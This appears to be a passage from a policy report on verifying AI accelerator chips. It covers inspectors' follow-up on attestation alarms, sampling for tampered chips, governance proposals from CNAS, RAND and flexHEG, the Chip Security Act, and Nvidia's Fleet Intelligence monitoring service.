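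Once the inspector has the second report, a restart can help explain the alarm. If the alarm persists, it probably comes from something lasting, such as a burned fuse or a faulty reference value. If it disappears, the cause may have been a software fault or a debug session that has since ended, so a clean latest report isn't enough reason to take the chip off the list.

The next step is to check the chip's serial number against the maker's unlock log and its service records. An entry explains the alarm only if the recorded work could have caused it. A memory repair can account for a changed measurement on a Hopper GPU but not for a flag that records invasive debug. The repair must also have taken place between the last normal report and the first suspicious one. In the example, inspectors can check all 105 chips this way without a visit, which leaves about 10 that justify one.

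On site, the inspector can examine the package for a disturbed lid, reworked solder or other damage, ideally by comparing it with photographs taken at delivery. Damage that no repair explains would be strong evidence of tampering. An intact package is weaker evidence that no tampering occurred, because a debug cable or an induced fault may leave no mark.

If doubts remain, the inspector can withdraw the chip from service and keep it under seal. Withdrawing 10 accelerators removes only 0.01% of the holder's stock, so an agreement could reasonably require it when the probability of guilt is about 50%, and perhaps as low as 5%, though a public accusation of cheating would need much better evidence. Withdrawal also allows the chip to be cut open for analysis, which nobody would want to do to a working accelerator because of one flag.

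The inspector should also examine some chips with clean reports, since half of the opened ones are among them. Random checks of these chips would probably find a large tampering programme but miss a small one. With only 5 opened chips among the clean reports, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 5% chance of including at least one, and an even chance would take a sample of about 13,000. If the country had opened 1,000 chips and 500 of them reported clean, a sample of 1,000 would include at least one about 99% of the time.

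### What governance proposals ask for

Several proposals combine remote reports with inspections but barely cover debug or lifecycle flags. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends making AI chips tamper-evident as a relatively feasible early step. Tampering attempts would leave indelible evidence, which could be secure enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware. Later chips would move towards full tamper-proofing, making inspections less necessary. CNAS also wants a way to track who owns each chip. The report's executive summary describes remote attestation of firmware and software but doesn't mention debug flags or lifecycle states.

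*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as deployable now, and attestation that can resist a state with physical access to the chip as still needing research. Inspection takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous, but remote reports could help inspectors decide where to go first. The paper also describes a four-level scheme by Brundage and colleagues for auditing AI developers. Its top level combines short-notice inspections, hardware attestation, continuous monitoring and destructive tests on samples of hardware. Brundage and colleagues consider the highest levels not yet feasible.

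The same paper summarises a report on hardware-enabled governance by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND builds on the H100's existing attestation features and its counters, which record how much computing the GPU does. One of its schemes would cut a GPU to 1% of its performance when its licence expired. As the paper describes them, these mechanisms measure or limit use, and the GPU would not have to report its debug state. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists protecting such licensing schemes against physical attacks by well-resourced actors, possibly including states, as an open problem.

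*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which makers could add to AI accelerators. A slightly earlier *flex HEGs memo* (2024) suggests that the device detect an opened chassis, for instance by monitoring a web of wires called an active mesh for breaks. It would then disable the chip. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the *Interim Report* design could also wipe secrets and permanently burn fuses.

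To an inspector, a disabled chip is one that has stopped reporting, and chips can stop reporting for other reasons. False alarms would also do much more damage, because at the 0.1% rate in the example, the mechanism would destroy about 100 accelerators a year that nobody had tampered with. Its designers would probably have to make it less sensitive, and it would then miss more real attacks. The flexHEG design does have one way to provide a lifecycle claim. It recommends building the controlling processor on OpenTitan or Caliptra, which both already keep a lifecycle state, so its designers would only need to specify how the processor reports that state.

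American legislation has concentrated on smuggling. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether somebody has diverted them to a forbidden country. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a version that the Michigan congressman offered in June, allows several mechanisms to count:

- Periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site.
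- Periodic "attestations" that all the chips are accounted for. These are statements by a trusted company, not signed reports from the chips, and the company must control how the chips are repaired and disposed of.
- Location checks that measure how the chip responds to a trusted server.
- Other methods that the Commerce Department finds convincing.

The text doesn't mention debug or lifecycle state. Its closest provision lets the department require reports when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, including when there is evidence of tampering. The rule would have to allow reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism, which gives an honest operator a chance to explain a false alarm. The department may also keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. It would have to study how tampering could defeat possible future mechanisms and how much that would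 cost. Huizenga says the text shouldn't be read as requiring kill switches, so it wouldn't require chips to disable themselves when opened.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a March version of the Act in which the reporting rule was mandatory. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that inspections are optional and only "periodic", since a holder with enough warning can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. The objection is especially strong for an inspection that follows an alarm, because a holder that knows which chip is under suspicion can replace it or arrange for it to break down.

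In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had approved adding the bill to the annual defence package with minimal changes. Congress had not yet passed the package.

Nvidia has begun combining reports and inspections on its own. In a technical post in May, Nvidia (2026) introduced Fleet Intelligence, a service for monitoring large groups of GPUs. ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей* describes a small program on each server that sends measurements of the GPUs' activity and health to Nvidia's cloud. The service checks firmware using Nvidia's existing attestation service and reference values, so it could presumably encounter the same innocent mismatches. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026),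 the service works with Hopper GPUs, but its cryptographic attestation covers only Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation.

At the end of November, Nvidia made the service compulsory for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the service already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and that Nvidia will also carry out physical inspections after delivery. The inspections are meant to check whether the chips are still in authorised locations, not whether somebody has opened them. Nvidia hasn't disclosed its enforcement procedures or any penalty for customers who don't comply.
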